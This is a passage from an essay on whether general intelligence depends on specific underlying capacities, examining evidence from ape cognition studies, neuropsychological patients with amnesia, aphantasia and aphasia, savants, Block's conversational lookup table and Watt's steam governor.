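Chimpanzees are a better test of the argument than mice, because they are closer to what people usually mean by "higher animals". For *The Structure of Individual Differences* (2010), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children 15 tasks about the physical and social world. Neither species showed a single factor across all 15 tasks. The children had separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks, while the chimpanzees had one for spatial tasks and one other.

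William Hopkins and colleagues asked whether such differences between chimpanzees are inherited. For *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), they used a modified version of Herrmann's test battery and the family relationships of their animals. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* describes this kind of data for 99 chimpanzees, with nine physical tasks, such as remembering where food is and choosing a working tool, and four social ones, such as following a gaze. Hopkins and colleagues found that some abilities were heritable and others were not. This is good evidence that the tests detect real differences between chimpanzees, but it doesn't show that the differences are general, since different genes could make memory and tool use heritable.

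Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, looked for specific capacities that the argument relies on. They gave 55 chimpanzees and 185 children three tasks each for working memory, inhibition and shifting attention. In one inhibition task, the animal had to choose between a closed box with hidden food and a transparent box with food it could see but not reach. The chimpanzees chose correctly only 16 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing. This result doesn't establish that they lack inhibition, because chimpanzees in other experiments have waited several minutes for a larger reward. In both species, scores on the three inhibition tasks did not correlate well enough to reveal a common factor, and neither did scores on the tasks for working memory or shifting attention.

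We need some reason to think that inhibition is a single capacity before we say that an animal has a general capacity without it, or lacks the general capacity because it lacks inhibition. The chimpanzee data don't provide such a reason, but they don't rule out a single capacity either, because 55 animals are too few for stable correlations.

In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Manuel Bohn and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species. The non-social tasks correlated substantially with each other. The social tasks correlated neither with the non-social ones nor with each other, which is odd if apes have anything like a general social ability. Bohn remarked in an Association for Psychological Science article, *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, that the clusters one would expect from humans were missing, and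 he asked what structure ape cognition has instead. Larger samples may help answer that question. *EVApeCognition*, released in 2026, combines data from 150 publications on 81 apes at one research centre, 78 of which took part in more than one study.

### Comparing individuals and comparing species

Other studies compare species rather than individuals. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled laboratory studies of primates and found that some groups, above all the great apes, did better than others across quite different kinds of problem. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland found in 2011 that primate species with many reports of tool use also tend to have many reports of innovation and social learning. In *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014) concluded that natural selection among primates has acted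 mainly on a general factor, which they call *G* to distinguish it from the *g* of individuals.

Two abilities can be highly correlated across species even if they are unrelated within each one. Suppose one species averages 3 on both a memory test and a reasoning test, and another averages 7 on both. Within each species, the two scores are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If we pool equal numbers of animals from each, the covariance of the scores is 4 and the variance of each is 5, so the correlation is 0.8. Yet knowing that an animal has a better memory than others of its species would not help us predict how well it reasons compared with them. Bohn's 48 apes came from four species, so differences between species may account for some of the correlations even there. For a similar reason, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*,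 called for studies of individuals within one primate species, and tested cotton-top tamarins.

To judge a particular chimpanzee that fails a memory test, we need correlations among chimpanzees. But a language model is more like a new species than an odd member of a familiar one, so the argument depends on whether kinds of creature with broad abilities also tend to have the specific ones. Comparisons between species are therefore more relevant to the argument, and they also support it more strongly.

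Comparisons between primate species also have weaknesses. Researchers have studied chimpanzees more than most monkeys, so they have had more chances to see chimpanzees innovate or use tools. Primates also share much of their anatomy through common descent, so a pattern across sixty related species is much weaker evidence about minds in general than the same pattern across sixty unrelated species would be.

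Humans don't fit a single scale very well. Herrmann (2007) pointed out that if humans simply had more general intelligence than other primates, they should be ahead by about the same amount on physical and social problems. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that when Herrmann and colleagues tested this, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones. However, Völter and colleagues note that the children also did better on two tasks about causes.

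### General intelligence or a set of adaptations

Some comparative psychologists doubt that animals have much general intelligence. Sara Shettleworth's standard textbook, *Cognition, Evolution, and Behavior*, treats cognition largely as a collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular problems, such as finding stored food or learning a song. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, survives winter on thousands of seeds it has buried. In 1995 Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues compared it with three related species that depend less on stored food. The nutcracker was better at remembering locations but not colours, whereas a generally better memory would have helped with both.

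The nutcracker has an outstanding specific capacity, but this capacity doesn't combine with others to form general intelligence. If all animal minds were like this, there would be no general intelligence in animals for the first step of the argument to be about. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make the related point that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for flying home from 100 kilometres away, any more than we would call a person intelligent for learning to walk. They attribute such skills, along with the nests of ants and bees, to evolution at the level of the species.

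Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, defended general intelligence in animals without denying specialisation. They argued that some specialised skills develop automatically and have a fixed content, while others are learned and become automatic with practice, as reading does in people. A skill that looks like a separate module can therefore be a product of general learning ability. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from specialised skills that there is no general intelligence. But it doesn't support the argument that general intelligence depends on specific capacities beneath it, because on this account the general ability comes first and produces many of the specific ones.

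Burkart and colleagues found the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said researchers still have to show that a statistical factor in animals measures intelligence. In humans, *g* predicts health, longevity and success at work. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in one wild bird species, females with better general performance had lower fledging success. This isn't decisive, since more intelligent birds need not have more chicks. The same study raises the more damaging possibility that the tasks correlate because they all involve associative learning, the linking of a cue to a reward or a punishment. All five of Matzel's tasks were learning tasks, so a mouse that forms associations quickly would do well on each of them even if it couldn't reason.

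The associative learning explanation also has problems. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (2019), van Horik, Langley and colleagues tested up to 187 pheasants on tasks in which the birds learned which of two colours hid food and then had to learn the reverse. The tasks were nearly the same except for the colours, yet most correlations between the birds' performance on them were weak. If associative learning were one strong ability behind every general factor, these correlations should have been stronger.

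Barack and Jaegle (2022) take the more radical view that the whole comparison is misguided. They argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, and that intelligences adapted to different niches cannot be ranked on a single scale. They are right that a nutcracker's memory is of little use where there are no seeds to bury. But some animals keep more of their abilities than others when their surroundings change, and that is largely what general capacity means here.

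### Deciding what a clever animal is doing

In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans could not count, but he had learned to stop tapping when he saw the slight head movement that questioners made, without noticing, as he reached the right number. Researchers now routinely use controls like these, which remove one possible cue at a time.

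Comparative psychologists have a rule of caution called Morgan's canon. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. His example was his terrier Tony, who opened the garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched Tony hit on the trick by accident and slowly get better at it, so he did not need to assume, as a visitor might have, that Tony understood latches.

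In a later edition, Morgan added that the canon allows us to explain an animal's behavior by a higher faculty when we already have independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. Independent evidence plays much the same role in the third and fourth steps of the argument.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued against the canon that denying an animal an ability it has is as much a mistake as crediting it with one it lacks, so a standing preference for one mistake needs a justification. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls the habit of denial "anthropodenial". It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. A single rule such as "choose the larger amount" may be simpler than fifty separate associations, even if following the rule seems to require a higher faculty. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), Simon Fitzpatrick proposed that we drop the preference and accept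 neither explanation until the evidence favours one. That seems the better policy for animals. It would weaken the fourth step, because a lack of independent evidence would be a reason to suspend judgement rather than to doubt.

Transfer tests can provide evidence of general ability. The experimenter trains an animal on one problem and then changes everything except the principle. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always had food under it. A monkey that had learned only to pick particular objects would have had to start again with every pair. Harlow's monkeys learned the early pairs slowly, but by the end they were nearly always right from the second attempt. If the first object they chose had food under it, they kept choosing it, and otherwise they switched. They had learned a rule that worked for new pairs, though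 it was still a fairly simple one.

Improvement on a repeated task is weaker evidence. In the 2023 study by Bohn and colleagues, an experimenter shook an empty cup, and its silence meant that the food was in the other cup. As a group, the apes performed at chance for most of the first 14 sessions and then gradually improved. They may have begun to reason by exclusion or learned to avoid a silent cup. Testing them with new containers that revealed their contents in some other way would help distinguish between these explanations.

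### The wasp that checks its burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a well-known example of an animal whose behaviour looks intelligent until someone interferes with it. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow as food for her young and leaves it at the entrance. She goes into the burrow alone, as though to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was in her burrow, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and she did the same thing each time.

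Dennett and other philosophers have used the wasp as a model of mindless routine. On this reading, the wasp's prudence is a fixed sequence in which the sight of a cricket at the entrance triggers an inspection, and she has no memory of having just made one. She would appear to have foresight but lack the memory it seems to require.

But when Fabre tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Fred Keijzer's *The Sphex Story* (2013) traces decades of retellings, which usually left out this second result. Fabre's interference was a sound test, since a routine and a flexible plan differ only when something goes wrong. But it was a mistake to treat one wasp's repeated failure as the limit of what such wasps can do.

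### How far animals support the argument

The second step holds only weakly for animals. Abilities tend to correlate positively within species, but mostly too weakly for us to infer much about an animal's other abilities from one poor result. At an average correlation of 0.185, an animal that scores two standard deviations below the mean on one task should score only about 0.4 standard deviations below it on another. Correlations between primate species look stronger, but they come from a single branch of the evolutionary tree.

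For the first step, Matzel's laboratory trained a specific capacity in mice. Practice on working-memory tasks improved the animals' selective attention and their overall performance on the five learning tasks. The benefit was smaller when the practice demanded less attention. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters decided which mice would practise. It suggests that general learning ability in mice depends partly on attention. However, the result comes from one laboratory, and working-memory training in people has mostly failed to produce similar benefits. The result also concerns how fast mice learn, and nobody has ruled out that a mouse without selective attention could learn by some other means.

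## People who lack an ability thought to be necessary

A few people lack an ability that thinking seems to require, because of a birth injury, a stroke or ordinary human variation. Studying what they can still do tests whether people need the ability more directly than any correlation between test scores. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have examined some of these people for decades.

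### What one or two patients can show

When a patient fails tests of ability A but passes tests of ability B, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. One good case is enough to refute the claim that B requires A. But it doesn't show that A and B depend on different parts of the mind, since the tests of A may be harder. If both abilities draw on the same supply of mental effort, and the tests of A take 70 units while the tests of B take 50, a patient with 60 units left will fail the tests of A and pass the tests of B.

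In a double dissociation, one patient passes B but fails A, and a second passes A but fails B. The first patient alone might show only that A needs more of some shared resource than B does, but then the second patient, who has enough for A, would also pass B. Together they are good evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly different things, though these need not be separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined an artificial neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage to another set impaired its reading of concrete words more, although no component was dedicated to either kind.

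A single person who has general intelligence but lacks a specific capacity can be enough to show that human intelligence does not require that capacity. It is difficult, though, to establish that the person really lacks the capacity and really has general intelligence.

### Growing up without memory for events

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory of events a person has lived through, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts and the meanings of words. According to one common theory, semantic memories begin as episodic ones. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, records particular events, and their gist gradually passes to the cortex while the details of time and place fade. If this is right, a child with a badly damaged hippocampus should have trouble learning to speak, let alone getting through school.

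In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus. The damage dated from birth in one, from before about the age of four in another and from the age of nine in the third. Their hippocampi were between 43 and 61 per cent of normal size, according to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (2020). They had great difficulty remembering day-to-day events. But all three went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were average or low average. Researchers now call the condition developmental amnesia.

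*Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports on a larger group of 18 patients. Their mean IQ was 95, where 100 is average, and their working memory, literacy and numeracy were normal. Their mean memory score, however, was 61, compared with 108 for matched controls.

One well-studied patient, whom researchers call Jon, regularly visits a London laboratory by underground. One day the station lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, and when someone asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" Jon had used general knowledge in place of a memory, which gives the right answer except on unusual days.

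Endel Tulving had already proposed that people can store facts without storing events, but can't store events without storing facts, so Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, welcomed the three cases. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola objected that the patients might have kept enough episodic memory to learn facts slowly and laboriously. Jon's case gives this objection some support, because he has a few genuine memories of events, and his hippocampus was more active when he recalled those than when he merely knew that something had happened. On the other hand, a hippocampus that has shrunk by about 40 per cent may have lost nearly all its neurons. The cases show fairly clearly that normal knowledge can develop without normal episodic memory, but not that it can develop without any episodic memory.

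The patient's age at injury seems to matter too. A woman known as PS, who suffered a lack of oxygen at 40, kept the vocabulary she already had but did poorly on words that had entered the language and people who had become famous after her injury. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts in another way, while an adult brain keeps relying on the damaged system. They caution that adult patients often have wider damage and that nobody has compared the two groups on the same tests. Reorganisation may be possible over a long period, since *Developmental amnesia*, by Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues, included five patients injured between the ages of 6 and 14. If young brains do reorganise in this way, whether a mind needs a part depends on whether it developed with that part.

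If Tulving is also right that episodic memory depends on semantic memory, these patients have lost a capacity near the top of the hierarchy. Their intelligence would then not be an example of a general capacity surviving without the capacities beneath it.

Intelligence tests also don't measure much of what these patients have lost. Children with developmental amnesia lose their belongings, get lost and fail to deliver messages, and *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (2023) reports that they cannot become as independent as their peers. Jon has a verbal IQ of 108, but *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* notes that his memory makes it hard for him to work. Agency, in the sense of managing one's own affairs over days and weeks, seems to depend on episodic memory much more than intelligence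 does.

### Remembering what one cannot picture

Two or three people in a hundred report little or no ability to form mental pictures, a condition called aphantasia. When researchers show a red pattern to one eye and a green pattern to the other, people usually see only one at a time, and most are more likely to see the red one if they have just imagined it. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found in 2018 that people with aphantasia don't show this effect, so the difference isn't just in how they describe their experience.

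Visual working memory is the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds after seeing it. Some psychologists have thought that it is the same thing as imagery, in which case people with aphantasia, who lack visual imagery, should be very bad at it. Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021), in *Visual working memory in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia had normal capacity but reported using different strategies. Unlike people with imagery, they did not remember vertical and horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones.

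An earlier experiment also points to different strategies. Keogh and Pearson (2011), in *Mental Imagery and Visual Working Memory*, changed the brightness of the background while people held a pattern in mind. This made people with strong imagery worse at the task but had no effect on those with weak imagery, who still did better than chance.

People who can't form mental images might remember a picture by putting it into words, such as "tilted slightly left". Knight, Milton and Zeman tried to prevent this in *Memory without Imagery* (2022). They showed people a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with random noise, and about nine seconds later asked them to turn a wheel to the angle they remembered. On half of the trials, people also had to remember the positions of some dots during the wait. The 20 participants with aphantasia, who all had the lowest possible score on an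 imagery questionnaire, did not differ significantly from 22 controls. A study of this size could easily miss a small difference, but it would probably have detected a large one. In *Aphantasia and visual working memory* (2026), the same researchers again found no direct evidence of impairment in behaviour or in patterns of brain activity.

Harder tasks may give a different result. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) lists several studies in which people with aphantasia did worse when they had to remember very small differences. In *Visual working memory performance in aphantasia* (Jacobs, Schwarzkopf and Silvanto, 2018), a woman with aphantasia did worse only on the trials that required the most precision. People with aphantasia also tend to recall fewer details of their own lives. Whatever they use instead of mental imagery seems to be good enough for most purposes but worse than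 imagery for some.

It is also unclear how much these people lack. They might have images without being aware of them. Phillips argues in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that many of them cannot imagine colour or brightness but can still imagine where things are and how they are arranged, which is enough for most of the standard tests. If he is right, they do not lack the kind of imagery that those tests require.

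Even if the people in these studies have no imagery at all, the evidence shows only that visual working memory, a specific capacity rather than a general one, can work without a component that seemed essential to it. Everyone in the studies had visual working memory.

### Arithmetic without grammar

Many philosophers have held that people think in language. Arithmetic looks like a good example, because changing the order of the numbers in 59 − 13 changes its meaning, much as swapping the nouns does in "The man killed the lion".

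Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested grammar and arithmetic in three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. For the grammar test, they gave the men a sentence and asked them to choose between two pictures, one with the roles reversed. They gave the arithmetic problems in written digits.

| | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
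| Written sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Division in either order (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men did no better than chance on the sentences but could mostly tell 60 ÷ 12 from 12 ÷ 60. Their scores on brackets look weaker. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right will get 24 instead of 6, but only 7 of the men's 52 wrong answers were of this kind, so they generally understood the structure and made other kinds of mistakes.

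The men could also hold only three to five spoken digits in mind, fewer than most adults. Varley and colleagues let them write down intermediate steps, which may have partly made up for their limited memory. P.R. could not directly say how many counters there were, so he counted aloud from one and stopped at the right number. He could not name zero, which this method cannot reach.

S.A. took part in another study some twenty years later, at 78. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) gave him and G.S., another man with severe aphasia, lists of numbers that changed according to a hidden rule. For example, 5, 7 might become 7, 5, 7. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither result differed significantly from those of people their age without brain damage. On a standard test in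 which people complete a pattern of shapes, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults and found that the language areas responded little or not at all as the logic problems became harder. Scans alone would have been weaker evidence, because a brain area can be active during a task that doesn't require it. For example, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) reports that judging pictured events engages the language areas in healthy people, but that S.A. and P.R. could make these judgements despite extensive damage to those areas.

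The main objection is that these men had lost grammar but not language. In the 2005 study, they matched single words to pictures with 86 to 100 per cent accuracy. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, argue that such patients may still have inner speech, and that patients who have also lost word meanings do badly on reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, so a patient may lose language and reasoning without one depending on the other. This is a good reason not to infer too much from patients who have lost both, but it gives no example of a patient who has lost words and can still reason.

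In one form of dementia, people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) reviews twelve studies of this form and finds that many patients could still calculate fairly well, although others could not. So some people can calculate with little grammar and others with little knowledge of what words mean, but this doesn't show that anyone could calculate with neither.

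All of these patients had learned arithmetic before they fell ill, and S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training. Their results show that an adult who already knows arithmetic can do it without grammar, but a child might still need language to learn it.

### Calendar calculators and a gifted linguist

Savants have the reverse pattern, an outstanding specific skill alongside low general ability. Some can name the day of the week for almost any date. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or two if there is a leap day in between. Over 28 years the shift is usually 28 + 7 = 35 days, or five weeks, so the calendar repeats. For example, the 31st of July was a Friday in both 1914 and 1942. Savants seem to learn these patterns by spending a great deal of time with calendars, often without being able to state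 them.

According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information*, a calendar savant can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as he can name the weekday of a single date, so he is not merely recalling dates he has memorised. The skill has structure, but it is confined to one subject. An autistic youth described in *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* was better with dates than most people, yet needed an adult's help every few steps to build a Lego model. The skill does not require low general ability, since the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway also had it.

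In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described Christopher, who could read and translate more than fifteen languages but could not look after himself. He scored near the average on verbal tests and well below it on non-verbal ones, including the kind of pattern puzzles that S.A. and G.S. did well. The three cases form a double dissociation between language and non-verbal reasoning, which makes it hard to believe that both abilities depend on a single general intelligence. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Christopher's difficulties began early in life and theirs began in middle age.

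Savants show that one excellent specific capacity is not enough for general intelligence, which is why people sometimes compare language models with them. They don't show that general intelligence can exist without specific capacities. If anything, they fit the view of the argument's defenders that general intelligence takes many such capacities working together.

### Missing one part or missing many

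The cases of amnesia, aphantasia and aphasia suggest that the human mind can often do without a component or replace it. But none of these people has a general capacity without organised components. P.R. counted aloud instead of finding the number word directly, much as an artificial pump replaces a heart. The counting was slow and roundabout, but it was still a procedure with steps in the right order.

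A defender of the argument can add that these people keep most of the usual hierarchy of capacities. The patients with developmental amnesia had normal working memory, the specific capacity that most plausibly underlies human intelligence, and S.A. and G.S. could keep track of a rule and test it against new examples. Moreover, a mind that can do without any one of its capacities may still need some of them.

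This is a good reply, but it gives up the strict form of the constitutive reading for the capacities in question. If people can be intelligent with very poor episodic memory or grammar, then normal episodic memory and grammar are not part of what intelligence is. The defender has to say instead that intelligence requires enough specific capacities, or enough of the right ones, and then explain how many are enough. Failing a single test would then no longer rule out intelligence by definition.

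The defender can also point out that most of these cases are rare. A single genuine counterexample refutes the constitutive reading, so rarity matters only to the evidential reading, which depends on how often intelligent systems lack a given capacity. But selective damage to the hippocampus is rare because few children suffer that injury, so its rarity is little evidence of how hard it would be to build an intelligent system without episodic memory.

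We can't tell from the 18 patients with a mean IQ of 95 how often people who grow up with very poor episodic memory become intelligent adults. Doctors diagnose developmental amnesia when memory is much worse than general ability, so a child whose injury had harmed both would probably have received a different diagnosis.

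## A lookup table that converses and a governor without separate steps

All the people in these studies reached their answers by some procedure, even one as roundabout as P.R.'s counting aloud. Philosophers have imagined a machine that answers just as well with hardly any procedure. They have also pointed to a real machine, the steam-engine governor, which does a delicate job without the steps one would expect. We can use the imaginary machine to test whether good performance needs anything organised beneath it, and the governor to test whether the parts have to be the ones we would have guessed.

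### A reply for every conversation

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a judge exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine could tell which was which. Some philosophers and computer scientists went on to treat good conversation as enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block put this view in its most defensible form, which is that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than average. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

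Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large and patient team of programmers lists them and keeps those in which one speaker's remarks are always sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list on tape and does nothing but look up replies in it. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth.

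Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant. On this view, the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because how a system produces that behaviour also matters.

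Nobody could build the table. Language models divide text into tokens, or word pieces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token conversations is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

Most of these are gibberish, which Block's own estimate left out. He assumed 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a one-hour conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table that used one atom per conversation could cover exchanges of only five sentences. A branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say would avoid much of the duplication, but it would still need about 10^750 branches if the judge types half the sentences.

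Block did not think the table's size mattered. Someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies is making a claim about the concept, and a merely possible counterexample can refute such a claim.

The example does not depend on typing either. Block argued that an intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. It could then see only a finite number of different things in a given time, and a table could store a suitable movement for each. Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983), in which a computer on Mars uses radio to control a body that looks and moves like a person's. The computer holds a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human would do, given a certain past and certain present stimulation. A person whose brain controlled their body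 by radio from Mars would still be thinking, so if Peacocke's body has no intelligence behind it, the reason must be how the computer selects its movements.

### What the table lacks

The table passes tests of specific capacities. It can repeat a string of digits and correctly answer whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s, because the programmers stored the right answers. A psychologist who only asked it questions would find every specific capacity on the usual list, take its general performance as good evidence of intelligence, and wrongly conclude that it was intelligent. One imaginary exception does not refute the third step of the argument, since good evidence can mislead. But it does mean that adding another ability to the list would not capture what the table lacks.

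The lookup table only echoes people who did their thinking long ago, but that causal history may not be why it lacks intelligence. Block imagined the same table coming into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers, and judged it just as unintelligent. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about so unlikely an event. But people also owe much of their ability to others, such as parents and teachers, and we still count the ability as theirs. Block said the same of a machine whose engineers had equipped it to learn and solve problems.

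A lack of organised parts seems closer to the truth, but the table does have some. Its tape, search mechanism and typewriter work in a fixed order that could be drawn as a flow chart. By Cummins's standards, though, this functional decomposition explains almost nothing, because the tape already contains nearly everything we wanted to explain.

The table also lacks a compact procedure, meaning one much shorter than the list of cases it handles. Adding by table takes one entry for every pair of numbers, or 10,000 entries for numbers of up to two digits and 10^20 for numbers of up to ten. A child at school learns 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and can then add numbers of any length, given enough paper. More blank tape wouldn't let the table do anything new, because its entries would be the same.

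Block discussed the objection that people, if we ignore death, boredom and limits on memory, could presumably converse forever, while the table would stop at the length its programmers had planned for. He readily agreed. But stating this difference requires talking about the mechanisms inside people, and his opponents wanted to define intelligence without doing that. He said the table lacks "richness" of information processing, suggested that this might have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he could not say much more.

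### Ruling the table out by its size

At a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. In the table, each extra sentence multiplies the number of conversations by 10^15. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) similarly excludes any system whose storage has to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. The universe has no room for a table that covers even fairly short conversations, so one such conversation can be strong evidence that a machine is not using a table. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also argues that the difference between exponential and slower growth is more than a practical detail.

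Block replied that Dennett's amendment already conceded the main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He added that the condition was ambiguous. If an intelligent system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking might also explode, but too late to matter. If the system only has to postpone the explosion, a trimmed table might qualify. Block imagined combining a small table with tricks like those of Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. This hybrid might fool a bored judge, but a probing judge would soon find remarks it couldn't answer well. The objection therefore weakens Dennett's definition more than it weakens Shieber's point about storage.

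Block also doubted that compactness is enough for intelligence. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to work out what that person would type. It needs no more equipment for a long conversation than for a short one, yet he thought it arguably would not be thinking. This example is much less convincing than the table, and he acknowledged that his case for it was incomplete. Many philosophers would say that the computer does think, because it would track everything the person's brain does.

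*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion about the table as well, and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. A tape recorded last year contains nothing about this morning's news, but Block pointed out that this need not be a flaw, because the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who would not have heard the news either. If the judge told the machine the news, the tape would already contain a sensible reaction.

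The lookup table example shows that storage alone is not intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence requires any particular set of parts. Block warned against that inference. He argued that if Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

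The table's size does give the first step of the argument some support beyond animals. Any system that handles a vast range of cases and still fits in a skull or a data centre must reuse the same resources many times, as the child reuses the same 100 sums, and that takes some organisation. But it does not follow that the reusable parts must include memory, counting or inhibition.

### A regulator that never calculates

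In the late eighteenth century, James Watt needed to keep the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a steady speed while the steam pressure and the load varied. An engineer today might use a computer that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the steam valve, moves it and starts again. Watt instead adapted a device from windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the valve, so when the flywheel turns too fast, the rising arms partly close the valve and less steam reaches the engine. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

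At a steady speed, an arm of length *l* settles at the angle θ from the vertical where gravity balances the effect of the rotation:

cos θ = g / (l ω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. An arm half a metre long settles at about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute, and at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute. The speed of the flywheel continuously changes the angle of the arms, and the angle continuously changes the speed through the valve, so the governor has no separate steps for measuring and calculating.

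The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists with *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He argued that internal representations, computation, step-by-step operation and a division into homunculi usually come together, and that the governor has none of them. Equations relating the speed and the angle explain how it works, and he thought minds might be explained in the same way. His later paper, *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), defended the claim that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis.

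Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the governor has separate components that work on different physical principles. Steam pressure drives the flywheel against the resistance of its load, rotation lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. To explain why the arms are there, we have to mention their job, which is to convert the flywheel's speed into a form that can move a valve. *Philosophy of Neuroscience* sets out a similar reply, that the equations alone do not explain why Watt put the arms in.

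The two philosophers also disagreed about whether the angle of the arms represents the speed. Bechtel seems to be right on the question of parts. If someone unhooks the linkage, the arms still rise and fall with the speed of the flywheel, but nothing regulates the steam.

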